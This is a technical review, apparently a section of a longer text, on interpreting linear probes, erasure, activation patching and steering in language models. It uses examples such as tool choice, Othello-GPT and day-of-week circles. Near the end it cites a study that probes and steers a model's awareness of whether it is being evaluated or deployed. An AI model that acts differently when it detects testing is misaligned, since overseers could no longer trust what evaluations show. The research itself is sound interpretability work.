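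Sometimes the architecture alone shows that a network can't use what a probe reads. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that a brain area can't use information in another area that has no influence on it, however convenient the information's format. The same is true of some vectors in a transformer. Attention in each layer reads the vectors that the previous layer produced, so no attention head reads the last layer's output. For a token in the middle of the prompt, that output serves only to score the next token, and the model discards those scores because the next token is already there. A probe on that vector might predict a decision very well, even though the vector can't affect anything the model does afterwards.

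### Information that the task never required

Networks also retain information that doesn't help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version, they used only past-tense sentence pairs, so tense couldn't help choose an answer. They then probed the trained networks for the tense of new sentences, half of which were in the present tense.

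For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate when the network had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% accurate when it had been trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Most of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the networks started with random word vectors, accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. Again, it made almost no difference whether tense could help with the task.

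In a more artificial test, networks had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings. The inserted letter was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Probes were less accurate on smaller networks, which suggests that networks retain irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

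These probes had a hidden layer of 200 units, so the experiments show that a nonlinear probe can decode unneeded information, but not that a linear probe can. The networks were also tiny and trained for one narrow task. A language model trained to predict all kinds of text has some use for tense, even if a particular decision doesn't depend on it.

### Conditions for calling a state a representation

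The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), proposed three conditions under which a pattern of activations represents a property:

1. The activations carry information about the property.
2. The system uses that information to perform its task.
3. An activation can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

A successful probe satisfies the first condition. To test the second, a researcher changes an activation so that probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give the same predictions as before. The output should then get worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model has to continue "The man with the children" and strongly prefers "is" to "are". After the researcher removes the information that the subject is singular, the model should be about equally likely to choose either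 word. If it switches to "was" instead, the intervention has probably disturbed information about tense.

To test for misrepresentation, researchers can correct the suspected error in a model's activation and check whether this corrects the model's mistake. For example, if a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, then changing the activation to represent "waltzes" as a noun should correct the judgement.

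*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third condition, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation by themselves don't explain why a system succeeds or fails. The condition also fits decisions poorly. An activation can misrepresent whether a word is a noun, but a decision is whatever the model then does. If an activation encodes "tool" and the model answers without one, some later computation has overridden that activation, and it would be odd to call the activation a mistake about the world. A claim about a decision therefore depends mostly on the second condition, use.

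Harding's test is an ideal, since no one knows exactly how later layers read a property. An intervention may remove what one probe reads but leave another readable trace, in which case the output may not change even though the network uses the property. The output may also change when the network doesn't use the property, because the intervention disturbed a different one. Harding therefore recommends training several probes for the property and several more for other properties that might explain the behaviour.

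### Erasing a direction

Researchers can remove a direction w from an activation x by subtracting the part of x that lies along it:

x − (w·x / w·w) w

A probe along w then gives every activation the same score. In the example above, erasing (0, 1) sets x₂ to zero and changes no decisions. Erasing the difference-of-means direction turns A and C into (0.4, −0.2), and B and D into (−0.4, 0.2). The model then calls a tool only on A and C. This changes two of its four decisions, again because the direction overlaps with x₁.

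Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this idea to BERT. Because information can lie along many directions, they trained a linear probe, erased the directions it used, trained another on what remained and continued until no probe did better than guessing the most common label. They then let BERT predict words from the altered vectors. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT could see the word it was predicting in this experiment, so its accuracy was about 94% before any removal. These are the results in percent:

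| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

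Erasing part-of-speech information hurt BERT's word predictions far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that BERT uses this information to predict words. Phrase boundaries were also easy to decode, but erasing them made BERT's predictions very slightly better. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from erasure, although six properties are too few to estimate a correlation reliably.

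The first row is harder to interpret. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and the random control did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the erased label back to the model and retrained its output layer. Word accuracy recovered to 92.7% for fine parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing the relations had also removed other information.

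The result for phrase boundaries applies only to the final vectors, just before BERT predicts a word. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers. The result also depends on the task. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, erasing the ends of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. This small difference suggests that BERT uses the ends of phrases in that task.

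Erasure can therefore show that later computation depends on a set of directions, but not whether the network uses the named property or something that correlates with it. When erasure has no effect, the network may still have read the information at another layer, from another token, or from a nonlinear copy that the linear probes missed.

### Swapping activations between runs

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from the same place in another. If the model calls a tool on prompt A but not on prompt C, a researcher can run C, insert A's activation at some layer and see whether the model now calls a tool. The inserted values come from a real run, so they are less artificial than an arbitrary change, although their combination with the rest of C's activations may be new.

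Swapping a whole vector transfers everything in it. In the two-number example, this makes the model call a tool on C but doesn't show whether x₁ or x₂ was responsible. Swapping only x₂ gives (−1, 3), and the model still doesn't call a tool. To test a probe's direction, researchers therefore have to swap only the part of the activation along that direction.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, did this for the choice between tools. For each tool, they averaged a model's activations at the last prompt token over two or three example requests. Subtracting one tool's average from another's gives a direction from the first tool to the second.

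At 29 layers across five models, swapping the full difference between the activations for two requests closed at least a fifth of the gap between the two tools' scores. At those layers, swapping only the part along the tool direction had 30% to 84% of the full effect, and random directions of the same length had a smaller effect. The tool direction therefore carries part of the choice, but the rest of the activation also contributes.

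Swapping the full activation at the last layer and last position is uninformative because it always transfers the next word, regardless of how the model chose it. Even at earlier layers, the conclusion depends on what researchers measure. If they check only whether a probe in a later layer changes its prediction, they learn that one activation influences another, but not whether either influences the answer.

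### Steering the choice of a tool

Wu and colleagues also added the tool directions to the activations of new requests. To steer a model from one tool to another, they added 0.7 times the difference between the two tools' averages, once, at the last prompt token. Their list of 15 invented tools gave 210 ordered pairs. Eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters called the target tool in 56–78% of the pairs, compared with at most 1% without steering. In the three models they examined most closely, random vectors of the same length switched the tool in at most three of the 210 pairs.

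However, these headline figures come from steering at the last layer, where success is least informative. With u for the difference between the output weights of the first tokens of the two tool names, steering changes the margin between them in proportion to

u · (μ_b − μ_a)

where μ_a and μ_b are the average activations for the two tools. (The normalisation step doesn't affect the sign once its fixed gains are included in u.) If the model itself prefers tool b on the requests for b and tool a on the requests for a, this number must be positive. Adding enough of the direction will then always favour b's name over a's, whatever the model computed in earlier layers.

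To see whether the steering did anything more, they compared the tool direction with one built only from the output weights of the tool names. The output-weight direction switched at least as many pairs at the last layer, but fewer in the middle layers of three models. They then removed the part of the tool direction that overlapped with any of the fifteen names' output weights. At the last layer, the remainder switched at most two pairs, but at the best middle layers it still switched 92% to 100% as many as the full direction. This result gives stronger evidence than the headline figure does that the models use the tool direction to choose a tool.

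The researchers picked those middle layers using the same requests they tested, though the advantage persisted on held-out requests. The direction may also represent what a request is about rather than which tool the model will choose, since a text encoder given only the request identified the required tool about as well as the model's activations did. But steering between tools that all handle airline bookings still succeeded for 52% of pairs in Gemma 3 4B and 44% in Qwen 3 4B, so a broad topic is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

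With real tools from ToolBench, another benchmark, the success rate fell to between 23% and 37%. Steering usually produced a tool from the right domain, such as finance, but often the wrong tool.

### Why successful steering is not conclusive

A large push can take an activation outside the range that the network normally encounters. Suppose the two-number model also has an MLP unit that computes max(0, x₂ − 5) and adds the result to the evidence for a tool call. The decision now depends on

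x₁ + max(0, x₂ − 5)

On the four prompts, x₂ is either 3 or −3, so the unit outputs zero and doesn't affect the model's decisions. Adding 12 to x₂ on prompt C gives (−1, 9). The unit then outputs 4, the total becomes 3 and the model calls a tool. Steering therefore succeeds through a unit that was inactive on all four original prompts.

Random pushes of the same length probably wouldn't expose this problem. In a vector with thousands of numbers, a random push would barely change x₂, so the unit would stay inactive in this control. Testing smaller changes to x₂ is more useful. Moving x₂ from −3 to 3, the full range in the data, has no effect on the decision.

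This objection applies less to the experiments by Wu and colleagues, because they shifted activations by only 0.7 times the difference between the two tools' averages. Their experiments also address the concern that steering simply promotes particular words, at least in the middle layers. That concern is greater for the experiments on decisions before reasoning, where researchers added a vector at every generated token.

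Even a small, well-placed push may change the decision because part of it overlaps with what the network uses, while most of what the probe reads has no effect. The difference-of-means direction in the example is ambiguous in the same way.

### Information missing from the model's answers

In other experiments, a probe does well but the model itself answers poorly. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, gave eight models written descriptions of engineering sketches. The descriptions listed lines, circles and their coordinates, but left out the constraints between them. The task was to label a pair of elements with one of eight options, such as "parallel", "tangent" or "no constraint".

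The researchers measured performance by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each label, then averages over the labels. Guessing would score about 0.125. Linear probes scored 0.683 to 0.725, while the models' own answers scored 0.028 to 0.344. Mistral 7B chose "coincident" for 99.8% of the pairs. Correcting for bias towards particular labels raised the models' scores to between 0.142 and 0.380, so this bias explains only part of the gap.

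The gap shows that information about the correct relation was linearly decodable and that the models made little use of it when they answered. It doesn't show that the models made a decision and failed to act on it, because the probes predict the correct relation, not the model's decision. Much of the information was also decodable without training the models. Probes on copies of the models with random weights scored 0.475 to 0.546, and a nonlinear classifier given only the coordinates scored 0.697.

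Liang and colleagues also tried patching. They added noise to the input for one element, kept the cases in which this changed the probe's prediction, and then restored the element's original activation. Restoring it at the fourth layer brought back the probe's original prediction 75% to 84% of the time. Because they measured the probe's prediction, this doesn't show that the models used the information to answer. They measured steering by its effect on the models' answers, and it mostly failed. At the highest strength, steering from "no constraint" towards "parallel" changed at most 7.0% of answers to "parallel", while steering in random directions changed up to 8.2%.

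Fine-tuning on only 400 labelled pairs raised the scores of three of the models from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699. The original models may already have contained useful information that wasn't connected to their output. But fine-tuning can also create new features, as the researchers acknowledge, so the improvement doesn't establish what the original models could use.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found a gap that narrowed as a model trained. They gave OLMo 3 32B a list of nine sentences and added a vector to its activations at one of them. The vector was four times as long as a typical activation. The model then had to identify that sentence. A linear probe read the activation at the last token of the prompt.

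Early in the model's training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, which is exactly chance. In the fully trained base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. These figures are for a change at the first layer. When the change came a few layers later, the fully trained model was right only 37.7% of the time.

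In the early result, the probe clearly decodes information that the model's answers don't reflect. This may be weak evidence about introspection, because the model at that stage may not have been able to follow the question. The probe also learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model had none. The later agreement doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe decodes. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the model's answer depends on the features that the probe reads.

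Before the network was trained, the same probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. Attention with random weights evidently passes traces of a large disturbance on to later tokens. A probe can read those traces even though the network has never learned to use them.

### Why failed steering is not conclusive either

When steering fails, the cause may be trivial. Four of the invented tools in the study by Wu and colleagues had names beginning with "get", such as get_weather and get_news. Steering never made any of the eight models switch from one of these tools to another. Steering at the last layer affects only the first token of the name, which is "get" for all four, and the model then completes the name from the original prompt. When the researchers gave every tool a different first token, steering towards these four worked about as well as towards the rest.

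The direction may also differ from one prompt to the next. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the researchers turned the last prompt activation towards a direction built separately for each question. Across 25 tasks, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's direct answers from 46% to 85%, and that of Qwen 2.5 7B from 52% to 86%. When they used each task's average direction for all its questions, accuracy was 46% and 50%, no better than without steering. Someone who tested only the averages would have concluded that steering doesn't work on these tasks.

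The gains don't show that the models could have found the answers on their own. To build each direction, the researchers copied activations from the model's written reasoning into a direct answer and used the answer key to see which ones made that answer correct. Some of those activations may simply have carried the answer. Still, the comparison shows that when an average direction fails, this is weak evidence that no more specific direction exists.

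The same doubt applies to the failed steering on geometric constraints, since Liang and colleagues used one average direction for all the sketches. They also added it at the tokens that describe the elements rather than at the position where the model answers. By the layer where they applied it, later tokens may already have copied the relevant information. They didn't scale the added vector to the size of the activations, so the steering may have been too weak in some models.

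Networks can also store the same information more than once. Suppose the two-number model had a third number, x₃, always equal to x₁, and the model called a tool whenever x₁ + x₃ was positive. On prompt C, both are −1. Adding 1.5 to x₁ alone brings the total to −0.5, so the model still doesn't call a tool, even though it uses x₁ on every prompt. Erasing x₁ alone would change none of the four decisions, because x₃ has the same sign as the original total. To measure how much the decision depends on the two copies, a researcher would have to intervene on both.

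## If a probe fails, is the decision absent?

When a probe predicts a decision on new prompts, its weights prove that a linear readout exists. A probe that scores at chance shows only that one training run, with one label and activations from one layer and token position, didn't find a readout. Another weighted sum may predict the decision, and later layers may still extract it in several steps.

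A chance-level score is uncertain. If a test set has 100 prompts with a tool call and 100 without, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.04. A measured AUROC of 0.50 is therefore compatible with a true value of 0.57.

### Looking in the wrong place

The best layer to probe differs between models. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, trained linear probes to estimate how badly language models would predict each token. The best layer was 18% of the way through Gemma 3 4B and 79% of the way through Qwen 2.5 0.5B. Token position can matter as much. The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest that a probe for refusal could fail at the end of the user's instruction and succeed a few tokens later.

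Averaging the activations over all tokens avoids having to choose a position, but it can hide a decision that only one token carries. If the two classes differ at one token by three standard deviations of the noise, a probe on that token has an AUROC of 0.98. Averaging over 100 tokens divides that difference by 100 but independent noise by only ten, so the classes end up 0.3 standard deviations apart and the AUROC falls to 0.58. If every token instead carried a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, a probe on the average would have an AUROC of 0.98, and a probe on any single token would have one of 0.58.

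An attention probe learns which tokens to read. In the version from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, each head of the probe computes

output = Σ a_t (v·x_t), with a_t proportional to exp(q·x_t + ct)

where x_t is the activation at token t, the weights a_t add up to one, and training sets q, v and c. In tests on two small Gemma models, averaging beat the last token on one collection of datasets and lost to it on another. Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat averaging on the first collection, but they weren't clearly better than last-token probes on the second. Yet an attention probe can imitate a last-token probe by making c very large. Where it scored lower, training had failed to find a readout that the probe was able to express.

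Too little training data can make a probe's score misleadingly low, even when the score looks stable. Carmichael trained probes on Qwen 2.5 0.5B, whose activations have 896 numbers, and measured how well the probes' scores correlated with the model's errors after adjusting for its confidence. The correlation stayed near 0.15 as the training set grew from about 134,000 to 403,000 tokens, then rose to 0.215 at 538,000 and 0.248 at 896,000. With the smallest training set, the standard deviation across repeated runs was only 0.005, so agreement between runs doesn't show that a probe had enough data.

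The type of training text can matter more than the amount. On Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe trained and tested on web pages had a correlation of −0.029. A probe trained on Wikipedia articles reached 0.191 on web pages. So a usable direction existed, but the probe trained on web pages missed it, perhaps because web pages gave noisier labels.

A probe can also fail because the activations were compressed first. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the ten directions along which the activations varied most captured only 3.7% of the direction that Carmichael's probe used, so a probe restricted to those ten would have missed nearly all of it.

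### Othello-GPT and the wrong label

The best-known false negative in probing involves Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model learned to predict the next move from the sequence of squares played, without ever seeing the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

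Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, which was not much better than the 26.7% error rate on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, but on the untrained network they were wrong on more than 25% of squares. They concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation did not have a simple linear form.

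In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda considered a different explanation after seeing how a single neuron behaved. On odd-numbered moves, it responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another. On even-numbered moves, it responded to the same squares with the colours exchanged. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, so Nanda relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move.

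With these labels, linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023). For colour, linear probes reached 75.0% and nonlinear probes 98.7%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for ownership succeeds even on a one-layer version of the network.

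Converting between the two labellings only requires knowing whose turn it is. Let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let o be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then t × o.

| To move | Disc | Owner | t | o | Colour, t × o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | mine | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Black | white | yours | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| White | black | yours | −1 | −1 | +1 |
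| White | white | mine | −1 | +1 | −1 |

If o lies along some direction in the activations, a linear probe can read ownership. But the black discs have (t, o) at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the white discs are at the other two corners of the square, so this is the XOR problem again and no weighted sum of t and o gives the colour. Colour equals ownership when Black is to move (t = 1) and is reversed when White is to move (t = −1). So Nanda's linear probes were almost perfect when he trained and tested them only on odd moves or only on even ones. Each probe also worked reasonably well on the moves it wasn't trained on once he reversed its output.

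A probe could reach the 75% accuracy for colour without any information about colour. About 53% of the squares are empty, so a probe that identified all of these and guessed the colour of every disc would be right 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time.

Nanda and colleagues also added the ownership directions to the activations, to make the network treat one player's disc as the other's. The average number of predicted moves that were wrong for the altered board fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it, so the network uses ownership to choose moves. It doesn't need colour, because swapping the colour of every disc and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged.

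Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" when choosing a label. The same mistake can make a decision probe fail. If a prompt randomly assigns "yes" to option A or option B, a model may represent "yes" linearly and combine it with the assignment only in its last layers. Before those layers, a probe for "A" or "B" fails even though a probe for "yes" or "no" succeeds.

### When the probe does the computing

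The nonlinear probes that Li and colleagues trained predicted colour correctly, but Nanda suspects that the probes computed it themselves by extracting ownership and whose turn it was, then combining the two. A probe with one hidden layer can do that. Most of the computation would still have happened in the network, because the same kind of probe did badly on an untrained network and so couldn't work out the board from the moves alone.

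A successful intervention based on a probe shows that the network uses something the probe detects, but doesn't identify its format. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their nonlinear probe's output changed to a different colour for one disc. The network's predictions then matched the altered board, with 0.12 errors on average. This seemed to support a nonlinear format, but adding a single ownership direction worked just as well, so the adjustments had probably changed ownership too.

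A small nonlinear probe is most informative when it succeeds on the trained network but fails on an untrained copy and on the input embeddings, because this shows that the trained network has computed most of what the decision requires. The evidence weakens as the probe grows. A probe as large as the model's remaining layers, with access to every token's activation, could repeat their computation and predict every greedy decision.

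A model could represent a decision in a nonlinear format. Suppose it asks a clarifying question when the evidence for and against a tool call is nearly balanced. One number in its activations, e, measures the balance of evidence from −3 to 3, and the model asks whenever e is between −1 and 1. It doesn't ask when e is below or above that range, so no single threshold on e separates the two decisions. If the low and high groups are equally large, ranking prompts by e gives an AUROC of 0.5, whether higher or lower values are taken to predict asking. Two MLP units that compute max(0, e) and max(0, −e) make the decision linearly readable, because their sum is the absolute value of e, and the model asks when that is below 1. If a linear probe fails before this layer and succeeds after it, the failure correctly indicates that the decision wasn't yet explicit, even though the activations already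 contained everything needed to make it.

Whether a format counts as linear also depends on which quantity the researcher names. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activity equals the square of a distance. The neuron encodes the distance nonlinearly but linearly encodes the squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity.

### Features that need more than one direction

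Some features occupy a plane instead of a line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles for calendar arithmetic, for example to find the day two days after Monday.

A linear probe can still identify each day. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and the probe uses the direction that points to Monday. Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, and the other days score less, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. But because Tuesday and Sunday have the same score, someone who tried to capture the whole feature with this one direction would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't distinguish them.

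A linear probe can fail to read a decision that depends on the day of the week. Suppose a booking assistant represents the seven days in order around a circle and accepts deliveries only on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. No straight line in the circle's plane separates these days from the others, because the segment from Monday to Wednesday crosses the segment from Tuesday to Thursday. A linear probe for "accepts" would fail on this circle, even though a day's position on it determines the answer.

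The shape of a feature doesn't establish what it encodes, either. The 2024 study also concluded that the circles represent time as continuous, with later hours shifting a day towards the next one. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026). Clock times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as far as clock times did. Almost all the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle. A probe for the hour confined to this plane would find almost nothing, although another direction in the same activations mostly encodes the hour.

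### A signal that some models lose

Carmichael reports one of the most systematic negative results. Carmichael calls the probe's target "decision quality" but measures it by per-token loss, the −log of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The probe therefore estimates how wrong the model's prediction is rather than what the model will choose.

The model's output already gives a good estimate of the loss, which is usually high when even the most likely next token has a low probability. Carmichael therefore adjusted the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss for the top token's probability and for the length of the activation vector. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the correlation fell from 0.549 to 0.282 (0.514 to 0.289 in a revised version of the study), so about half of it was redundant with the model's confidence.

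In some models, much less remained:

| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Adjusted correlation, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 0.286 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 0.093 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 0.313 |

The six Pythia sizes with other architectures scored between 0.208 and 0.382. In the two weak sizes, no layer came close to that range, and nonlinear probes reached at most 0.172. A second version of Pythia 1.4B, trained on data without duplicates, scored 0.100. Carmichael concludes that architecture determines whether the signal stays readable among models that share a training recipe. Training also matters when recipes differ, since Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same broad architecture.

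The evidence for an effect of architecture is weaker than the title suggests. Among the eight Pythia sizes, two pairs share both depth and number of heads. The two lowest scores would belong to one of these pairs by chance in 2 of 28 cases, or 7%. Depth and number of heads also change together in the weak models, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Chance events during training are another possible explanation. Pythia 1.4B scored 0.314 early in training, fell to 0.113, recovered to 0.214 nearly halfway through and ended at 0.106. If training had stopped near the halfway point, the model would have counted among the healthy ones, so its architecture can evidently support the signal.

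Some probes may also have had too little training data. The standard amount was 350 tokens for each number in the activation, but the probe on Qwen 2.5 0.5B had needed more than 450. Carmichael replies that the probes on the weak Llama models had over a million tokens each. Pythia 1B also has activations of the same width as Pythia 1.4B, and its probe did well with the standard amount. Still, the amount needed may differ between models, and training the weak models' probes on a range of larger datasets would test this directly.

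A probe can also get a low adjusted score even though it predicts its target. In Llama 3.1 8B, the adjustment removed 75.8% of the correlation, which implies that it was about 0.38 beforehand. The probe predicted the loss fairly well but provided little information beyond the model's confidence. Similarly, a decision probe could provide no information beyond the logit margin even though the activations encode the decision.

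### What a well-supported negative result needs

A failed probe needs a positive control, another label that the same kind of probe should be able to predict from the same activations and number of examples. If probes for tool calls and for the language of the request both fail at the last prompt token, the fault is probably in the data or the code. But success on an easy label such as language doesn't show that the probe could detect a weakly encoded one. A researcher can measure the probe's sensitivity by adding a known vector to the activations for half of the prompts and shortening it until the probe can no longer tell the two halves apart.

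In Mendi and Bent's study of when an assistant should speak, the probe succeeds after the reasoning, which serves as a control close to the decision itself. But the decision could still be encoded in a different format before the reasoning. To rule that out, researchers need to try all layers, several positions, other plausible labels and a small nonlinear probe. They also need to show that more training examples no longer raise the score, and to report a confidence interval.

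Patching can test an activation without labels. If swapping the whole activation between two prompts with different decisions changes what the model does, the activation carried something relevant that the probe missed. If the decision stays the same for many pairs of prompts, the later layers don't depend on that activation alone and may read the decision from other positions.

Running the same prompt repeatedly can show that there was no decision to find, for example when half the runs end in a tool call and half don't.

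## How can probe scores be compared across prompts and model sizes?

Suppose a linear probe predicts a small model's tool calls with 85% accuracy and a larger model's with 91%. A model encodes its decision more explicitly when a single weighted sum of its activations recovers more of that decision. The six-point gap supports this conclusion about the larger model only if the two models' decisions were equally hard to predict and the two probes had the same chance to fit their data. The same conditions apply when comparing prompts on a single model.

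### Each model supplies its own labels

A decision probe takes its labels from the model, so two models produce two sets of labels even on the same prompts. Suppose a small model calls a tool on 50% of the prompts and a larger one on 88%, and both probes are 90% accurate. Always guessing the commoner decision would be right 50% of the time for the small model and 88% for the larger one. The share of the possible gain over this guess is

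(accuracy − share of the commoner decision) / (1 − share of the commoner decision)

This is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80 for the small model and 0.02/0.12 = 0.17 for the larger one. The same accuracy is therefore a strong result for the small model but a weak one for the larger model.

The corrected figure is also noisier when one decision is much more common than the other. On 1,000 test prompts, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points. The correction divides this by 0.50 for the small model and by 0.12 for the larger one, so their corrected figures have standard errors of about 0.02 and 0.08. AUROC doesn't need the correction, but if the larger model doesn't call a tool on only 120 of the 1,000 prompts, the probe's AUROC depends heavily on those 120.

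Base rates can differ even more than this. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every logic problem, while larger models in the same family did not. Rewording a prompt can similarly skew a single model's answers toward YES or NO.

Two decisions with the same base rate can still differ in how predictable they are. A larger model might follow a simpler rule, such as calling a tool whenever the request mentions a date. One way to check is to train a probe on each model's activations for *both* models' decisions. Here are some invented AUROCs:

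| | Small model's decisions | Larger model's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on small model's activations | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Probe on larger model's activations | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Probes trained only on their own model's decisions score 0.85 for the smaller model and 0.91 for the larger one. Nearly all of this difference comes from the labels, because the larger model's decisions are easier to predict from either model's activations. Switching to the larger model's activations adds only 0.01.

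### Wider activations

Activations have 896 dimensions in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 4,096 in Llama 3 8B. By Cover's function-counting theorem, a probe on the wider activations can fit more random labellings of the same prompts. It also has fewer training examples per weight, which can lower its score on new prompts. Training both probes on the same number of activation directions removes this difference.

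Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained probes to detect whether a short text involves a concept such as ambition. They compressed the activations to the 20, 40 or 80 directions along which a separate set of texts varied most, then repeated the test with the whole activation. These are the accuracies for ambition, in percent:

| Model | Layer | 20 directions | 40 | 80 | All |
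|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15 of 24 | 76 | 78 | 82 | 89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 15 of 26 | 77 | 80 | 83 | 91 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 of 32 | 74 | 78 | 80 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | last | 75 | 80 | 85 | 89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | last | 74 | 82 | 86 | 90 |
| Llama 3 8B | last | 73 | 84 | 88 | 92 |

With the whole activation, Llama beats the smallest model by two or three points. With 80 directions, it leads by three points at the last layer but trails by two at layer 15, and with 20 directions it trails at both. The table therefore doesn't support the claim that the larger model generally encodes ambition more explicitly. Layer 15 is also a poor point of comparison, since it is 63% of the way through Qwen2.5-0.5B but 47% through Llama 3 8B.

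Abdelwahab and colleagues also trained probes with random input tokens or random labels. Accuracy fell to about 50% in every model, so the probes weren't succeeding by memorising. These controls don't measure how well the prompt's wording alone predicts the label. In Llama 3 8B, a probe on the average of the token vectors before the first layer reached 87%, so the network's layers can have added only about five points to the 92% in the table, and any difference between models has to fall within those five points.

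Compression can discard the decision itself, so it helps to vary the number of directions kept, as Abdelwahab and colleagues did, and check whether the ranking of the models changes.

Alternatively, researchers can keep all the directions and match the number of training examples per weight. At ten examples per weight, Qwen2.5-0.5B needs 8,960 prompts and Llama 3 8B needs 40,960. This gives the larger model's probe far more data, which may not be fair either. A learning curve for each model, which plots probe accuracy against the number of training prompts, lets readers compare the models at equal numbers of prompts or at equal numbers of examples per weight.

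### The best of 80 layers

Larger models usually have more layers, and researchers often report the best one. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 80% at every layer and the test set has 400 prompts. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the expected best score is

true accuracy + c × standard error

where c is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.95 for 24 layers and 2.43 for 80.

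| Layers | True accuracy | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 80% | 83.9% |
| 80 | 80% | 84.9% |

The 80-layer model appears one point better although the two are identical. In practice, errors at different layers are correlated. If the correlation between every pair of layers were 0.75, both excesses would halve and the difference between the models would shrink to about half a point. Searching over token positions too creates more opportunities for a high score by chance.

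In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) computed 480 difference-of-means probes on Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of six training datasets and 80 layers. For each dataset, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on a set of testing and deployment prompts, and reported that same AUROC. The six selected probes scored from 0.642 to 0.829.

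The probe chosen for later experiments scored 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for a random direction at the same layer. Luck is unlikely to explain this gap, because even with a standard error of 0.03, the best of 80 independent, useless probes would score only about 0.57 on average.

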